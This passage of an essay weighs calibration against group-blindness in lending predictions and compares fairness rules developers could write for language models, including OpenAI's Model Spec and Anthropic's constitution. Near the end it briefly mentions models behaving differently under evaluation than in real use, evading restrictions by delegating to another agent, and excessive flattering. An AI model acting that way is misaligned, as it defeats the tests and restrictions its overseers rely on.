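3. The algorithm reads the label and gives it as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

This seems perfectly fair, because the algorithm ignores the rooms and nobody could make better predictions. Now suppose the coins are distributed as in the table and land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

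| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm meets calibration within groups but fails the other ten criteria, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. If the algorithm is fair, none of the ten criteria it fails can be necessary for fairness. Hedden finds it plausible that fairness requires calibration, because otherwise the same score would mean different things in different groups, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

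Calibration and blindness can conflict even in predictions about coins. Suppose the coins' labels are missing, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all those in room B 30% of the time. Only an algorithm that uses the room can be calibrated. Hedden says that if the two requirements can't both be necessary, he would be inclined to give up blindness, which would favour the calibrated lender. But he acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression, so the example can't test Hellman's worries about race.

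His conclusion also covers only predictions, and he allows that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

### Replies to Hedden

Viganò and colleagues reply that people differ from the coins in Hedden's example. A coin's label describes that coin, and someone could check it by tossing the coin many times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to estimate the risk from other defendants. Viganò and colleagues think that judging someone this way needs a special justification, and they suggest that equal error rates might be part of it. Their argument shows that the coin example leaves this possibility open, but not that fairness requires equal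 error rates. Hedden also has a version without coins, in which an algorithm makes calibrated predictions about loans or crime and the people are then sent to rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, and it is hard to see how that would be unfair to anyone because of their room.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that fairness doesn't require calibration either. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

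| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of "qualified" verdicts that are right | 84% | 27% |

A paired test would show no bias, even though the verdict "qualified" means something different for men and women. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would call the process fair, and he sees no reason to judge algorithms differently. If the committee gave men a few extra points, its verdicts could still be right more often for men, but it would be odd for the men to complain that the committee was biased against them.

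The example doesn't quite contradict Hedden. It concerns yes-or-no verdicts, and in Hedden's coin example, predictions of heads are also right more often in one room than in the other. To test calibration as Hedden defines it, the committee would have to give each applicant a probability. The example also resembles Case 2 more than Case 1, because ignoring group helps the group that has suffered discrimination. In Case 1, a lender that ignores group denies loans to B's good borrowers, and far fewer people would call that fair just because the lender passed a paired test.

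Another problem is that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, imagines scores that are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, which stands for an 80% chance of the outcome. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but in 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race therefore can't establish what the score means for Emily. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group.

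One response is to require calibration only for groups that matter socially. Hu discusses Benjamin Eva's argument that even this is too strict, because errors can cancel out. In Eva's example, an insurance score overstates the risk of older drivers at one level and understates it at another. Hu answers that the cancellation is little help to an older driver with good credit who is treated as riskier than they are.

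Hu's argument weakens the claim that a calibrated score does justice to each individual. In Case 1, the 500 people in B with scores of 80% might be 250 renters who repay at 90% and 250 homeowners who repay at 70%. A lender without data on home ownership would be calibrated by race but would score the renters 10 points too low and the homeowners 10 points too high. But Hu doesn't deny that there may be other reasons to want calibration. A lender that knows the errors in its scores differ by 20 points between two groups has a reason to correct them, even if other errors remain.

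### Who bears the errors

Any rule based on averages will get some people wrong. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical electricity company that uses customers' car, postcode and year of birth to identify those with a 5% risk of leaving an unpaid debt of about €1,000. If the company charged each of them €50 to cover the risk, 95% would be paying for debts they would never run up. The prediction is accurate for the group and doesn't use anyone's race or sex.

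The next table counts only applicants with short job histories, because both lenders treat everyone else alike.

| | Would repay but refused: A | Would repay but refused: B | Approved but default: A | Approved but default: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, blind | 120 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, calibrated | 120 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Case 2, blind | 0 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Case 2, calibrated | 0 | 300 | 40 | 0 |

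In Case 1, most of the blind rule's errors are refusals of good borrowers in B. They would get loans if the lender knew their group, but the rule refuses them because people in A with similar files repay less often. So a blind rule can still refuse people because of what others do, and those others can come from any group.

The calibrated rule refuses 120 good borrowers in A because of their group, and they can complain that people in B with identical files get loans. But the blind rule would have refused them too, so they lose only equal treatment from the change. The blind rule denies loans to the 400 in B. Their complaint seems more serious, though someone who regards any racial classification as demeaning may disagree.

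The calibrated lender's decisions are harder to defend in Case 2. The 300 good borrowers in B would have got loans under the blind rule, but are denied them because of how other members of their race repay. If past injustice lowered that repayment rate, their complaint is stronger under Hellman's principle. But the blind rule would also lead to losses for the lender and harm to the people in B who took loans and defaulted.

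Equalising error rates between groups would distribute the mistakes differently, but it wouldn't give every good borrower the same chance of a loan. Castro and Loi argue this in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, responding to Sune Holm, who had used a principle about fair chances to defend such measures. If a lender approves everyone with a long credit history and nobody with a short one, each good borrower's chance is either 100% or 0%, whatever their group's average.

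Better information can reduce the number of people with a complaint. Suppose rent records divide B's short-history applicants in Case 2 into 300 people who repay at 80% and 200 who repay at 30%. The calibrated lender would approve the first group, and the number of good borrowers it refuses in B would fall from 300 to 60. On Eidelson's account of respect, a lender that could easily get those records has a duty to look at them before it relies on race.

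## Rules that developers could write, compared

Philosophers can leave open whether an accurate generalisation wrongs anyone, but a company that releases a language model has to choose how to train it to respond when a user uploads two loan files. Several companies have published how they intend their models to behave.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a rule that, when the model helps users make decisions, it shouldn't discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless this is "legally or contextually required". OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, root, so neither the businesses that build on the model nor their users can switch it off.

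OpenAI illustrates the rule with two identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, which should get the same mark. This is a paired test with an obvious answer, because a student's name doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. The wording is less helpful in the lending example, where group does help predict repayment. OpenAI also tells the model to ignore "irrelevant details", but that excludes group only if group is irrelevant. The one exception it mentions is an age limit for a service, so it's unclear whether a risk score that uses sex counts as "contextually required".

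The rule also lets users ask about groups. For example, OpenAI wants the model to answer a question about average SAT scores by ethnicity. A loan officer could therefore ask for group B's average repayment rate and then apply it to an applicant without the model's help.

In another pair of examples, the model should refuse to write "no white people" in a roommate advertisement but agree to write "no parents". Yet the US Fair Housing Act generally bars landlords from turning away families with children. If a developer writes "protected traits" without listing them, the model has to work out which traits are protected and which law applies.

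OpenAI has revised the document three times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

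Two of the additions apply to decisions about people. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), the model should consider the people who appear in a task, such as loan applicants, as well as the user, and follow the social and professional norms of the setting. If those norms allow several methods, the model should briefly point out important trade-offs that the user would probably want to compare. In Case 1, it could tell the lender that dropping job history would bring in 700 more borrowers and cost $5,000, but only if it had the repayment records.

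*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new spec with an earlier version and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are unchanged, and one rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, which could describe either a campaign against a minority or an ordinary résumé filter that rejects 95% of applicants. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The two proofs have the same fault. The fairness rule quoted above comes from the 2025 text, so anyone who relies on its exact wording should check the current version.

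A published rule is also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between companies' specifications and their models' behaviour, and cites as an example an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

### Anthropic's constitution and the usage policies

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution includes fairness and equality among many values for Claude to weigh. It also gives users some protections that operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, can't remove. For example, Claude should refuse to help with illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics.

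This protection depends on the law, so its effect varies by country and by task. It also applies to users, and a job applicant whose résumé an employer uploads is usually not a user. Claude is supposed to care about other people affected by its work too, but the constitution doesn't say whether it should take their group into account when estimating their prospects.

Usage policies govern what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit and insurance without human review. Google has had a similar rule since December 2024. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the output in several high-risk areas, but only when the output goes to consumers, so it might not cover an employer's internal screening tool.

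None of these policies specifies how a reviewer should treat group membership or what counts as a review. An employee who clicks "approve" on 400 rejections in an hour might satisfy their wording.

### Five specifications

A developer could be more precise. Here are five rules as a developer might write them:

1. **Ignore group.** "Do not use the person's race, sex or other protected traits, even if they appear in the file."
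2. **Redact the file.** "Before the system assesses a file, remove protected traits, names and every field on the attached list. Assess only what is left."
3. **Use group data only to build and test.** "Staff may use group data to train and check the system. The system may not receive it when assessing a person."
4. **Use group where it is accurate and lawful.** "For the tasks on the attached list, use protected traits where they make the estimate more accurate and the law allows it. For all other tasks, ignore them."
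5. **Estimate only.** "Report an estimate and how uncertain it is. Do not recommend a decision. The person named by the deploying organisation decides."

The table applies them to the lending example, where the only facts in the file are group and job history.

| Specification | What the system sees | Test before release | Approved in Case 1 | Approved in Case 2 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
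| Ignore group | The whole file | Compare its answers with those it gives when group is absent | 800 A, 500 B, if the instruction works | 1,000 A, 1,000 B, if the instruction works | Group still shifts the answers |
| Redact the file | Permitted fields | Try to guess group from what is left | 800 A, 500 B | 1,000 A, 1,000 B | Other fields reveal group |
| Build and test only | Permitted fields | Compare scores with repayment in each group | 800 A, 500 B, or everyone without job history | 1,000 A, 1,000 B | Staff find errors that they may not correct |
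| Accurate and lawful | Group, for listed tasks | Check accuracy by group and what the outcome measures | Race or sex: 800 A, 500 B. Age: 800 A, 1,000 B | Race or sex: 1,000 A, 1,000 B. Age: 1,000 A, 500 B | Biased records, or the wrong weight on group |
| Estimate only | Depends on the rule for the estimate | Check the estimates and what reviewers do with them | The reviewer decides | The reviewer decides | The reviewer accepts every score |

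The entries for age assume US lending law and two groups who are both under 62.

### Small errors near the threshold

The first rule is the easiest to adopt, but experiments show that such instructions often fail. The effect of a failure depends on how close people's scores are to the threshold. In Case 1, the blind score for short-history applicants is 74.3% and the threshold is 75%, a difference of less than 0.04 logits. In Case 2, the score is above the threshold by about the same amount.

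The best instructions that Tamkin and colleagues tested left an average gap of about 0.15 logits between groups. Suppose a lender's model has a gap of that size in B's favour, split evenly around the blind score. In Case 1 it would score short-history applicants at 75.7% in B and 72.8% in A, so the lender would approve the 500 in B and refuse the 200 in A. These decisions happen to match the calibrated lender's. In Case 2 the scores would be 67.4% in B and 64.0% in A. The lender would approve the 500 people who repay at 60% and refuse the 200 who repay at 80%, a worse result than either rule would give.

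A small average gap doesn't rule out such errors. A developer has to test files close to the threshold and compare the answers with those for files that never mentioned group, as Christian and Mazor did.

### How much redaction is enough

Redaction avoids this problem if the remaining fields don't reveal the applicant's group. A developer could test that by training a second model to guess it from the redacted file. In the lending example, a model that guesses B for short job histories and A for long ones is right 65% of the time. If the file also includes the postcode, the best guess is right 90% of the time.

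Someone then has to set a limit. A limit of 80% would allow job history and exclude the postcode, and group B would get 450 fewer loans in Case 1 and 450 more in Case 2. A limit of 60% would exclude job history as well, and everyone would get a loan in both cases. The choice of limit therefore determines who gets loans, but the test can't show whether a given limit will give a group more loans or fewer.

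A redaction list also has to suit the task, since a hospital may need to know which languages a nurse speaks. The developer of a general-purpose model could supply a redaction tool with a default list, but only the hospital knows which of the redacted details it needs.

### Testing with group data

Under the third rule, staff can find out whom the blind scores misjudge. In Case 1 this requires some lending at a loss, because the blind lender has no repayment records for short-history applicants. To be reasonably sure that B's true repayment rate is above 74.3% when it is in fact 80%, the lender needs about 200 loans to short-history applicants in B. (With 200 loans, the margin of error is a little under six points.)

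The lender is not allowed to pick those borrowers by group, since that would use group to decide about a person. It has to draw at random from the whole pool, so it needs to make about 280 loans to reach 200 people from B, with the other 80 going to A. The expected loss is $2,000, which is a small price for learning that the scores are 14 points too high for A and 6 points too low for B.

Even after learning this, staff still can't correct the scores by group. They could look for new information, such as rent records, or drop job history. If the groups are races, dropping a field to help one of them is legally risky in the US. Train-then-mask would also satisfy this specification, but the approvals in both lending cases would be the same as under the blind rule.

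The third rule is also vulnerable because a team under pressure to equalise results can train the system until it infers people's group from other fields, as the image networks of Lohaus and colleagues did. The team can still report truthfully that the system never receives the group field. A developer who adopts this rule should therefore also state which kinds of training it permits.

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in real use. OpenAI's October 2026 revision partly addresses this. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or evaluation, so that developers can measure its safety properly.

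### Knowing when group should matter

The fourth rule requires a system to treat group as relevant in some tasks and irrelevant in others. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have this ability, which they call difference awareness. For example, US law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both when asked whether they must register is wrong.

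The researchers wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, and put them to ten models. Some sets concern facts, including laws, and others concern values, such as whether calling someone a terrorist is more harmful when the person is Muslim. In each set, some questions call for treating two groups differently and others for treating them alike.

The researchers score separately how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and how often it is right to do so when it does. Suppose 1,000 questions call for a distinction and 1,000 don't, and a model distinguishes between groups on 600 of the first kind and 200 of the second. It scores 60% on the first measure and 75% on the second, because 600 of its 800 distinctions were called for. A model that never distinguishes between groups would pass every paired test but score zero on the first measure.

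Models such as GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, both from 2024, seemed almost unbiased on existing tests but did much worse on these questions. Prompts that told models to avoid bias could also make them less likely to draw correct distinctions. So a developer who trains a model to ignore group everywhere may make it worse at tasks where group matters.

The value questions are less conclusive than the factual ones, since they depend on the researchers' view of the right answer. The tests also don't show whether a model gives group membership the right weight in a prediction. A model could correctly identify sex as a factor in heart disease and still exaggerate its effect on a patient's risk. Wu and Xiao found that models made this kind of error when weighting proxies. A hospital that uses the fourth rule would need to test for both problems and check that its records measure health, not spending.

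The list of permitted tasks is the hardest part to write. It has to name the trait as well as the task, because using age may be lawful for a task where using race isn't. It also needs a date, since doctors used race in kidney and lung formulas for years before their professional societies recommended against it.

### Handing the decision to a person

The fifth rule doesn't replace the others, because the system still needs a rule for making its estimate. A lender who sees that an applicant has a 74% chance of repaying would need to know whether that figure is a group-blind average or specific to the applicant's group.

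A good reason to separate the estimate from the decision is that the right threshold differs between organisations. The short-history applicants in Case 1 narrowly miss one lender's 75% threshold, but the bank that Wattenberg and colleagues imagined has a threshold of 70% and would lend to all of them. A company that builds a model for thousands of lenders can't know what a default costs each of them.

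Human review is less useful when the reviewer has no more information than the system. If the lender sends every applicant within five points of the threshold to a loan officer, the officer gets all 700 short-history files in both cases, which take about 117 hours to review at ten minutes each. The files are identical apart from group, so an officer who can't ask for more information can only apply the system's threshold, consider the applicant's group, or guess. If the officer can ask for rent records, the review can add information the system didn't have.

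A release test for this rule also has to cover the reviewers. The organisation could include deliberately wrong estimates and count how many the reviewers catch. It should also check whether reviewers override the system more often for one group than for another. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could override the algorithm's scores but corrected little of the bias.

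### Who should choose

Under OpenAI's current division of responsibility, as described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers, meaning its business customers, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developer.

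In most respects, the deploying firm has the stronger claim to choose the rule. It has the outcome records, knows the consequences of each mistake and answers to the courts where it operates. It can also fit the rule to one task. The model's developer usually lacks the firm's information, and a single rule for every customer would be wrong for some of them.

OpenAI gave another reason for leaving its customers broad latitude in the 2025 Spec. It trusted that businesses which impose overly restrictive rules on their users would be "less competitive in an open market". That may be true of a chatbot that annoys its users, but it doesn't protect loan applicants. They aren't the customers of the screening software, and most can't find out which model assessed them, so they can't take their business elsewhere. If a rule that treats applicants badly is profitable, competition favors the lenders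 that use it.

This is the main argument for a minimum standard set by the model's developer. In addition, only the developer of a closed model can edit its internal activations or retrain it, and the developer can run one large audit instead of leaving thousands of small employers to run their own. But a mistake in the developer's rule would affect every employer and lender that uses the model.

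The developer and the deploying firm could divide the work by what each knows. The developer could forbid clearly unlawful uses of group membership, publish how much group signals change the model's answers in common tasks, and provide tools for redaction and blinded copies. The deploying firm would then choose the fields, the threshold and the outcome to predict, test the system on its own applicants, and name the person responsible for the result. Firms too small to run tests would leave that part undone. The *Mobley* case shows that a software company may be liable for its own part in hiring decisions, so a supplier can't assume that a contract moves all responsibility to the employer.

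### When an operator's goal conflicts with blindness

Suppose the lender in Case 2 tells a general-purpose model to maximise profit and uploads files that state each applicant's race. Using race would earn the lender $25,000 more. The lender has set a goal without specifying a method, and under OpenAI's 2025 rule the model may not use race to reach that goal.

If the model left race out without saying so, the lender would believe it had the most profitable ranking available. OpenAI tells the model not to apply a higher rule silently if this would mislead the user, unless the rule is confidential. A better answer would rank the applicants without race and say so. It could also suggest lawful ways to improve the estimates, such as collecting more information about applicants with short histories.

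An operator may also ask for more equal results, for example by telling the model to shortlist as many women as men. This conflicts with blindness as directly as the profit goal does, so accepting one request and refusing the other would require a reason, such as a difference in the law. The model could still help the employer find out which requirements exclude women and whether the job needs them.

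A strict reading of "ignore protected traits" would make a model worse at estimating a hospital patient's risk of heart disease, because knowing the patient's sex improves the estimate. The law generally allows doctors to use this information.

Instructions that mention only a proxy are harder to judge. An operator might write "exclude applicants from North" when 90% of North's residents belong to B. The 2025 Spec instructs the model to refuse when a user reveals an unlawful purpose, to assume good intentions otherwise, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says they want to build one. By the same reasoning, it would refuse a lender who wrote "exclude North, because we don't want people from B" and comply with one who wrote only "exclude North". US law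 on proxies also depends on intention, but a court can order the lender to hand over its emails, while the model has only the prompt.

A rule based on effects would not depend on what the operator admits. The model could flag that the postcode is likely to track race and prompt the lender to confirm it has checked that postcode predicts repayment among people of the same race. This prompt concerns evidence rather than intent and is also useful to an honest lender, though a dishonest one could falsely confirm the check.

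Mowshowitz notes that under the October 2026 revision, the model also should not evade restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent told to ignore race therefore shouldn't pass the full file to a second agent and adopt its ranking. It could send a redacted file to a blinded copy, since that serves the restriction's purpose.

OpenAI also doesn't want a model to settle such conflicts by its own view of what is best for society. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The model would therefore need an explicit rule for cases like the two lending examples, or have to tell the operator that the choice is still open.
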